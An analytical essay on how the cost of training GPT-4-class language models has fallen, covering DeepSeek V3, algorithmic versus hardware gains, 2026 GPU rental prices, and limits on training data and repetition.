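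The eightfold fall also understates how much cheaper it became to match GPT-4's performance. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both better than the original GPT-4, so a smaller training run would presumably have matched the original. The chips would have cut the cost of that smaller run by the same factor of 1.6, so any further saving must have come from methods. Costs stayed low after V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. At $2 an hour, those hours would cost $4.2 million.

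### Amodei's fourfold yearly fall

V3 drew wide attention when DeepSeek followed it with a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's cost was about what one should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of maybe four each year.

Amodei includes in this rate changes to the model's architecture, ways of running the same model more efficiently on the same hardware, and new generations of chips. He calls each improvement a compute multiplier and says that every frontier company regularly finds them. Many are about 1.2×, some about 2×, and a few about 10×. Five 1.2× multipliers combine to make about 2.5×. In 2020 his team estimated that algorithms alone were improving by about 1.68× a year, and he thinks that pace has probably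 increased a lot since.

Amodei then applied the fourfold rate to V3. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". At that rate, a model of the same quality should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so a training cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been entirely normal. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

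Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, and his essay argues for stricter controls on selling chips to China. The rate of 4× a year is also a guess, but the reference run gives a rough check. The cost fell eightfold in about 2.3 years, or 2.5× a year, while at 4× a year it would have fallen about 24-fold. The two rates agree if matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken about three times GPT-4's compute, which seems plausible given how much better V3 is.

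Most of Amodei's 4× annual drop in cost would disappear if methods stopped improving. If chips contribute 1.3× to 1.5× a year, everything else contributes 2.7× to 3.1×, and only the chip part would clearly continue. The cost of a given model would then fall by a factor of about two over two years, compared with 16 on his trend.

Amodei adds that these savings rarely lead to smaller budgets, because companies spend them on training a better model. DeepSeek itself had far more hardware than $5.6 million would buy. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that it owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and he estimates that they cost around $1 billion.

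### Better software on the same chips

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Better software can reduce this waiting without changing what the model learns or how many FLOP its training takes.

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, measured how much updates to Nvidia's software helped during 2024 by running a GPT-3 training benchmark on 128 H100s with successive versions. With 16-bit numbers, utilisation rose from 34% to 54%, so the same training would take less than two thirds of the time. With 8-bit numbers, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, which lowered the cost of training GPT-3 from $218,000 to $162,000.

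If the reference run on H100s reached 54% utilization instead of 40%, its cost would fall from $28 million to $21 million. But larger runs are harder to keep efficient. Meta achieved 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, while Patel and Nishball measured 54% for the same model on about 2,300.

The gains also seem to shrink as a chip gets older. In a separate benchmark with a small Llama 3 model, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run at 54% can improve by less than a factor of two. Over a decade, it therefore hardly matters whether a freeze on methods also stops this kind of engineering. Each new chip probably starts with immature software and improves in a similar way.

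GPT-3 is also a rare case where training costs can be compared for the same model and amount of text. In 2020, the cloud company Lambda estimated that training it would cost over $4.6 million, according to Fortune. Patel and Nishball's estimate of $162,000 is 28 times lower, though it assumes 8-bit numbers and excludes the profit of whoever rents out the chips. With 16-bit numbers, 54% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, training GPT-3 would cost about $330,000, still 14 times less than Lambda's estimate.

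This is the best case here for the optimistic argument. A 14-fold fall over four and a half years is about 1.8× a year, without any reduction in FLOP. But part of it came from better utilisation, which has a limit, and Lambda's figure was only a rough outside estimate, so projecting this rate forward would be risky.

### Distillation

A developer can also save money by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The stronger model writes out solutions, and the weaker one learns to produce similar text without having to discover those solutions by trial and error.

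DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning in the last phase of training through distillation, using outputs from a model in its R1 series that had already learned to reason at length. V3's entire post-training used 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The $5.576 million does not include the cost of developing that R1 model.

Distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model. The original GPT-4 had no equally capable predecessor to learn from, but anyone training a GPT-4-class model in late 2024 could choose among several. The cost of matching an existing model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next improvement at the frontier.

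It's unclear how much distillation contributed to V3's low cost. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models. According to him, Anthropic didn't use any larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a developer could beat the original GPT-4 for tens of millions of dollars without distillation.

### GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the cost

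Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small open-source program for training language models. In January 2026, he used it to train a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s and cost about $73. OpenAI's original GPT-2 run in 2019 took a week and cost about $43,000. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

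The project's documentation on Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for Karpathy's run. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹, so the saving divides roughly as follows:

600 ≈ 92 (fewer FLOP) × 6.4 (cheaper FLOP)

The fall in cost per FLOP reflects both chip prices and changes in utilisation. Over seven years, training costs fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year from needing fewer FLOP and 1.3 a year from paying less for each one. The estimate of GPT-2's compute is rough. If the true number were half as large, the seven-year factors would be about 46 from fewer FLOP and 13 from cheaper FLOP, so better methods would still account for most of the saving.

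Karpathy's earlier reproduction of GPT-2, in 2024, helps to separate the two causes. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* attributes the lower cost mainly to the H100, because the hourly bill fell from $256 to $28. But by the FLOP figures above, OpenAI's cluster did about 1.7 times as much work per hour as Karpathy's, so the price of computation fell by less than the hourly bill.

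The 2024 and January 2026 runs both used a machine with eight H100s, whose rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour. The cost of a run fell ninefold, from $672 to $73, almost entirely because training took three hours instead of 24.

Of three later changes to nanochat that shortened training, better data saved by far the most time. Switching to 8-bit numbers and a slightly larger model cut the time by about 4%, and processing more text in each step cut it by another 5%. Replacing the training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut it by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and brought the cost down to about $48.

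Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, have made similar gains. They try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup from 77 successive improvements to the training code. METR cautions that training such a small model is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion parameters. The same caution applies to nanochat, whose model Karpathy compares to a kindergartener.

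### The cost of a GPT-4-class model under frozen methods

If training methods stopped improving, DeepSeek's recipe would still produce a GPT-4-class model for about $5.6 million, with GPUs rented at $2 an hour each. That cost would fall only as fast as the price of computation, apart from a limited gain from better GPU utilisation. If the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, another eightfold fall in training cost would take five to eight years.

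Any developer that hadn't yet used the existing methods at full scale would also get a one-time benefit. The $45 million that once paid for the reference run could now buy about eight times V3's compute. If the earlier scaling laws hold for mixtures of experts, that would remove about 30% of V3's reducible loss. Getting the same proportional improvement again would require another eightfold increase in compute, and developers would have no further reduction in FLOP to offset the cost.

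Growing capacity does not by itself make a training run cheaper. Lee estimates that in December 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could perform 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. That capacity came from the huge number of chips Microsoft had installed. Each run would still need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its cost would depend on the price of a FLOP.

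## How fast the price of computation falls

The price of a FLOP depends on whether a developer buys chips or rents them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar spent on chips grew by about 49% a year. During 2026, the price of renting an H100 rose by about half. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument, that compute is the one barrier expected to fall, therefore looks strong or weak depending on the price and period used.

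### Performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025

The 49% figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated how many AI chips of each kind companies sold in every quarter and what buyers paid for them. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

so a widely sold chip counts for more than a rare one. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second make 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations, or 6.1 × 10¹¹ per dollar at the $26,000 Epoch AI assumes for 2025. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and the result is the same. Switching to lower precision therefore adds nothing to the measured trend.

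Average performance per dollar across all purchases rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's.

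| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, late 2023 | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100, late 2023 | 0.82 |
| Nvidia H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

In 2023, an H100 gave only about 26% more performance per dollar than the A100, because Nvidia charged much more for it. The two Blackwell chips brought a much larger gain. The interval of 36% to 66% reflects how the 12 quarters scatter around the trend, and it can't be used to predict whether the next generation will resemble the H100 or Blackwell. Growth also seems to have slowed again by the end of the series. Epoch AI's quarterly data imply a gain of less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when Blackwell chips already made up nearly four fifths of spending.

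A longer comparison gives some support to the 49%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective, which is also a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. Speed per dollar grew more slowly between 2006 and 2021, doubling about every 2.5 years for graphics cards in general and about every two years for those popular in machine learning, or 1.3× to 1.4× a year. But those rates are for 32-bit arithmetic and don't reflect the hardware that Nvidia added for the shorter numbers used in training.

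The series is a better guide to the price of chips than to the cost of training. Epoch AI uses manufacturers' peak speeds, but the training runs described earlier reached a third to a half of the peak, so a new chip that is harder to use fully will deliver less than its specification suggests. The prices cover only the chip or module, not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. Except for the H100 line, each chip has a single price throughout, so the series omits later discounts. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips near their manufacturing cost, because those companies built them mainly for their own data centres, and an outside buyer would presumably pay more. The data end in December 2025, just before rental prices began to rise.

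### Where the gains come from

The P100 has about 15 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, and the GB300 has about 208 billion, or 14 times as many. This allows a rough division of the 37-fold gain:

37 ≈ 2.5 (more transistors per dollar) × 15 (more arithmetic per transistor)

Most of the gain therefore came from making each transistor do more useful work. The P100 was a fairly general processor. Starting with the next generation, Nvidia added units that only multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in training an LLM. These units use transistors very effectively, but a designer can add them for the first time only once. Further gains must come from refining the units or giving them more of the chip, and will probably be much smaller.

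Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, is easier to improve repeatedly, because chipmakers have introduced smaller transistors every few years for decades. Higher density lowers the price of computation only if the cost of making each square millimetre of chip rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it.

Lower precision has also made chips faster, as manufacturers have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and the numbers may be too coarse for training long before that. A developer who still trains with 16-bit numbers could gain up to a factor of two by adopting known 8-bit methods, in addition to the trend in Epoch AI's series. Going further would require new methods, which a freeze would rule out. Epoch AI's series suits this question because it adjusts for bit width, though a chip that became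 faster only at 4-bit arithmetic could still score higher without being any better for 16-bit training.

Memory and networking determine how much of a chip's peak speed a training run can use, but they don't change the peak itself. For a run at 40% utilisation, perfect memory and links between chips would make training at most 2.5 times faster. In practice, much of the work on memory only keeps utilisation from falling as arithmetic gets faster.

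The price of computation also includes the seller's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, partly because Nvidia's price includes its high margin while Google's figure is close to its own cost. If competition removed the entire gap, buyers would gain the equivalent of a little over two years of progress at 49% a year. This gain would happen only once, and a shortage could push margins up instead.

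### Whether the fall will slow

In 2023, the magazine Asterisk gave physical reasons to expect a slowdown. By its figures, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose, even as transistors kept shrinking. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.5-fold gain in transistors per dollar between the P100 and the GB300, although selling prices also include memory and profit. By either measure, cheaper transistors have contributed little to the fall in the price of computation since 2016.

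Transistors may soon stop shrinking. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch on or off, and when that energy gets close to the random energy of heat, the transistor starts to switch by accident. One estimate that Asterisk cites puts this limit at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, which the industry was expected to reach by 2030. Other materials might lower the limit. Printing sets another limit, because chipmakers print circuits with light and can't print features much smaller than its wavelength. The head of the industry's forecasting group expected this technique to reach its limit around 2029.

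Asterisk's most pessimistic forecast was about memory. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed had increased 90,000-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, had increased only 30-fold. Asterisk calculated that if developers never let the time spent moving data more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. This forecast had failed by early 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used an estimated ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Memory makes computation more expensive, but each chip added to a cluster brings its own, so total bandwidth grows with the number of chips. Asterisk also acknowledged that better software could ease the problem.

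Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation today but could become a large part later. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt data centre can hold about 24,000 GB300s, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts for each. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one costs about 20 cents an hour, which is 4% of the price if the chip rents for $5 an hour. If chips stopped getting more energy-efficient, the electricity for a given computation would keep costing the same, so the total cost could never fall more than 25-fold, however cheap the hardware became. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, it would reach this limit after about eight years. Chips will almost certainly get more efficient over that time, so the true limit is further away.

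Chips can still get faster without smaller transistors. According to Asterisk, stacking transistors in layers could increase density at least tenfold by 2030, and special-purpose designs might add up to another tenfold in speed. It describes light-based computing and other replacements for the transistor as too uncertain to rely on. Stacking is less promising for prices than for speed, because manufacturers still have to make every layer and find a way to cool it. A chip with ten times the transistors at nearly ten times the cost would hardly lower the price of computation.

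The record since 2023 suggests that computation will keep getting cheaper, at least for now. After Asterisk published its warnings, Blackwell roughly doubled the computation that a dollar of chip spending bought. But the 15-fold gain in arithmetic per transistor came largely from a design change that Nvidia can't repeat, and limits on density could slow progress before the end of the decade. The rate of improvement seems more likely than not to drop below 49% at some point in the next ten years.

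### Rents in 2026

Until late 2025, rents fell roughly in line with the optimistic argument. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing capacity each month. In the price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the price of the same computation fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year. Most observers expected a further fall as Blackwell chips arrived.

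The one-year price of an hour on an H100 rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By April, the price was the same as two years earlier and only about a fifth lower than in the first half of 2023.

Other providers of price data found the same reversal but disagree about its size and timing. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data. The H100's rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by early August, and the rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Ornn, which also brokers short-term contracts, recorded much larger rises for newer chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's data in October. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, an Asianet Newsable article that summarises the data, reports increases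 since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

Ornn's prices fluctuated. H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter before recovering, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) shows the B200's price rising from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. A price that doubles in under two months is weak evidence of what computation costs to produce, and the trend between any two dates depends heavily on which dates are chosen.

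Published prices also differ because they measure different transactions. In mid-October, a transaction index for neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour for the H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported. The neocloud Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Large customers negotiate long contracts privately, so list prices are a poor guide to what they pay.

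Reports of chip rental prices were mixed in late November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers, who said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had recently fallen 30% to 40%. It also reports that Ornn's hourly B200 price fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to November 28, the B200 rental price rose to $9.52 and the H100 price rose slightly to $2.95.

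In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had over-ordered (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn still considered rents fairly stable, though their data come mostly from neoclouds rather than the largest cloud companies. The fall in long contracts may be an early sign of a broader decline, or it may only mean that some companies bought capacity others needed more.

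### How rents can rise while chips improve

Chips with better performance per dollar lower the cost of supplying computation, but during a shortage sellers can charge more than that cost. Suppose a provider replaces its H100s with GB200s, which give 1.76 times the performance per dollar. It could charge 43% less for each operation and still earn about the same return on its chips. If the market had spare capacity, competition would force the provider to cut its price, and H100 owners would have to lower their rents to match. But if every GB200 has a customer waiting, the provider has no reason to charge less, and customers who can't get one will bid up H100 rents.

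This is roughly what happened in 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand mainly to AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and to image and video generation. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

High memory prices held back the supply of new computing capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return. As a result, chips that would have been cheaper per operation than older ones didn't reach the rental market.

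A shortage of power could also keep computation scarce, even after memory prices fall, because new power plants and grid connections usually take longer to build than chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the new demand pushed up the prices of data-centre space and of gas turbines, which operators use to generate their own power. A research arm of S&P Global Energy estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just for the AI servers it expects manufacturers to ship.

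Developers who buy chips avoid high rents, but the shortage still affects them. In November 2026, Omni's *Källor*, a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, reported that suppliers of data-centre GPUs regularly raised prices by as much as 45% after signing a contract. A buyer who paid the full increase would get only about 3% more performance per dollar from a year of hardware progress at 49%. Epoch AI's series ends too early to show how common these increases were.

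Better methods may have contributed to the high rents. Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data-centre company Crusoe, argued in October that more capable models let companies earn more from the same chips, which increases demand. He also claimed that H100s were renting for more than when they became available in 2023, according to a Korean news report by 고, *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. But Crusoe profits from high rents, and SemiAnalysis's one-year prices were still below their 2023 level in April. Still, if Lochmiller is right that better models raise demand, a halt in algorithmic innovation would remove some of the upward pressure on rents. Demand could keep growing as more people adopted existing models, so it's hard to say how much cheaper computation would get.

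### The reference run at 2026 rents

The GPT-4-sized reference run needs about 14 million H100-hours. Its cost depends heavily on the date and on which rent one uses.

| Date | Rent used | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | 1.70 | $24 million |
| January 2026 | Silicon Data | just under 2 | $28 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | 2.35 | $33 million |
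| August 2026 | Silicon Data | nearly 3 | $42 million |
| October 2026 | Neocloud transactions, EconoTimes | 2.74 | $38 million |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price, EconoTimes | 3.53 | $49 million |
| November 2026 | Implied price, EconoTimes | 2.95 | $41 million |

The Silicon Data figures give the cleanest comparison, because one provider measured both dates. They show the cost rising by about half in seven months. The November price comes from a different measure but gives nearly the same result. At that price, the run that cost $28 million in January would cost about $42 million, nearly as much as the $45 million estimated earlier for A100s at $1 an hour.

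Renting newer chips could have made the run cheaper or more expensive, depending on the rent. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at the same 40% utilisation the run would have taken 6.2 million B200-hours. At Silicon Data's August rents, it would have cost about $35 million, less than on H100s. At the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reported in November, it would have cost $59 million, far more than on H100s. Renters may be paying that much for the B200's larger and faster memory, which is especially useful for running finished models. A newer chip can therefore offer more performance per dollar than an older one to buyers, but less to those who rent it for training.

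### Over one year and over ten

Compute doesn't reliably get cheaper in any single year. Rents rose by about 50% in 2026, which is as much as chip performance per dollar improves in an average year, and they could rise or fall the next year. In the same Korean report, an executive at Nebius predicted that customers would buy all the capacity due in 2027 and that 2028 might be similar, but his company sells capacity. The cheaper long contracts of November suggest that rents could fall. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors turned down deals with companies building markets in computing capacity because they couldn't tell whether the shortage would last.

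Over a decade, a shortage matters much less, because the gains from better chips multiply and the effect of scarcity does not.

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.6× |
| 1.2× | 6× |
| 1.3× | 14× |
| 1.4× | 29× |
| 1.49× | 54× |

If rents stayed at twice their normal level for the whole decade, a yearly gain of 1.3× would compound to a sevenfold gain instead of a 14-fold one. Prices would fall to any given level about two and a half years late. A drop in the yearly gain from 1.49× to 1.2× would have a much larger effect, cutting the ten-year gain from 54-fold to sixfold.

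A gain of between sixfold and 30-fold over ten years seems reasonable. The lower end assumes that transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and that stacking and new designs help only modestly. The upper end matches the older trend for machine-learning chips. A 54-fold gain would require designers to keep finding improvements as large as the switch to matrix units, and energy use per operation to keep falling. Premise 3 is therefore probably true over a decade, but the 49% rate is too optimistic to use as the forecast. A developer planning next year's training run shouldn't count on any fall in price.

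## Whether training data can keep up

The amount of training text limits how far cheaper compute can lower a model's loss. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, adding parameters doesn't reduce the data term, B/D^β.

### The loss that remains when data is fixed

Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3 405B. With the published constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the two terms are

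A/N^α = 406.4 ÷ (4 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.046

B/D^β = 410.7 ÷ (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 0.084

so the reducible loss is about 0.13. Unlimited compute with no new text would remove the first term and leave the second, which means it would remove only about a third of the reducible loss. Most of that gain comes early.

| Extra compute | Reducible loss removed, same text | Reducible loss removed if text grows too |
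|---|---|---|
| 10× | 19% | 30% |
| 100× | 28% | 51% |
| 1,000× | 32% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 35% | 100% |

This calculation extrapolates the fit a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula mainly to models with no more than about 16 billion parameters, each trained on a single pass through its text. The answer also depends on the fitted constants. The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a smaller data term, and with it unlimited parameters would remove somewhat more than half of the reducible loss.

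Evidence also suggests that the formula underestimates the loss of large models when text is scarce. Because it adds the two terms separately, it predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million tokens and found that the increase was greater for larger models. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds that the formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

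### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most widely used estimate of the stock of public human-written text, which they revised in June 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes or 1,750 tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

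Epoch AI then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Only 10% to 40% of web text seems good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and training on the same text several times is as useful as training once on three to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because that figure counts repeated passes, it corresponds to about 60 trillion to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

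Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,500 times as much compute as GPT-4. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the scaling laws, because small models are cheaper to use. This could bring the date forward by about a year.

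Researchers still relied on this estimate in 2025 and 2026, and newer figures are compatible with it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training sets, contains over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, while typical training sets contain up to 20 trillion.

However, the dates assume that spending on training keeps rising. If budgets stay flat and only the price of compute falls, demand for text grows far more slowly, because the optimal number of training tokens rises roughly with the square root of compute. If compute per dollar rose sixfold to 30-fold over ten years, a training run would grow from 15 trillion tokens to between 37 trillion and 82 trillion. There is probably enough distinct text for that. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, however, only 20 trillion to 33 trillion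 distinct tokens would be available, and developers would have to start repeating text within the decade.

The possibility that data may run short is mainly a problem for anyone who hopes to keep up the historical pace of improvement by spending more. Under the re-fitted scaling law, each GPT generation needs about seven times as many training tokens as the one before. Starting from 15 trillion tokens, the next generation would need about 105 trillion and the one after that over 700 trillion. Developers could reach the first figure by repeating some text, but the second exceeds the central estimate of the total effective stock of data.

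### Training on the same text again

Developers of large models have usually made only one or a few full passes, called epochs, through their training data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, to measure how much further passes help (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). One of the largest trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

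They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have done as well:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. Four passes over the text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

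In the example above, four passes over the 15 trillion tokens would lower the data term from 0.084 to about 0.058, and endless passes would lower it to 0.039. Repetition can about halve the part of the loss that a larger model can't reduce. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

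The formula overestimates how well models perform after very many passes over the data. In the formula, repeating data eventually stops helping but never does harm, whereas some models in the experiments got worse when they trained for too long. Muennighoff and colleagues expected better regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising) to prevent this.

### Unlimited compute and limited text

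In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and so did adding parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

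The first remedy was to strengthen weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data were all tuned for each model size, the loss always fell as models got larger, smoothly approaching a limit.

Their second remedy was ensembling, an old technique that trains several models separately from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The models learn different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

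| Method on 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters and models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinity. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data. An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member processes every token, but distillation largely fixes this. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

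These gains take far more compute than standard training. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the tuning rule of Kim and colleagues implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as a single pass with a model of the size usually recommended for 200 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found their lowest loss on 100 million tokens at about 7,000 times the usual compute. At frontier scale, a decade of falling prices wouldn't come close to making such an increase affordable on a constant budget, though a developer could get part of the benefit for less.

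Several groups extended this work in 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law and shows that strong weight decay reduces the penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman et al., 2026) shows that hyperparameters tuned on small runs work poorly on larger ones. On 100 million tokens, the method from Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more compute. By adjusting the hyperparameters to the size of the run and adding ensembles, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

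Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, pushed repetition furthest, to a total of 960 passes over 100 million tokens. They built an ensemble by saving many versions of a few models during training, rather than training each member from scratch, and trained each version partly to imitate the one before. They estimate that an ordinary baseline would need 12.9 times as much text to do as well. But going from 256 passes to 960 lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987, so returns were already very low.

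Some advances were smaller than they first seemed. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, get more out of repeated text than ordinary LLMs. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with standard weight decay, but the two kinds of model performed about equally when both were trained with stronger weight decay. Hiding some tokens while training an ordinary LLM still helped, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

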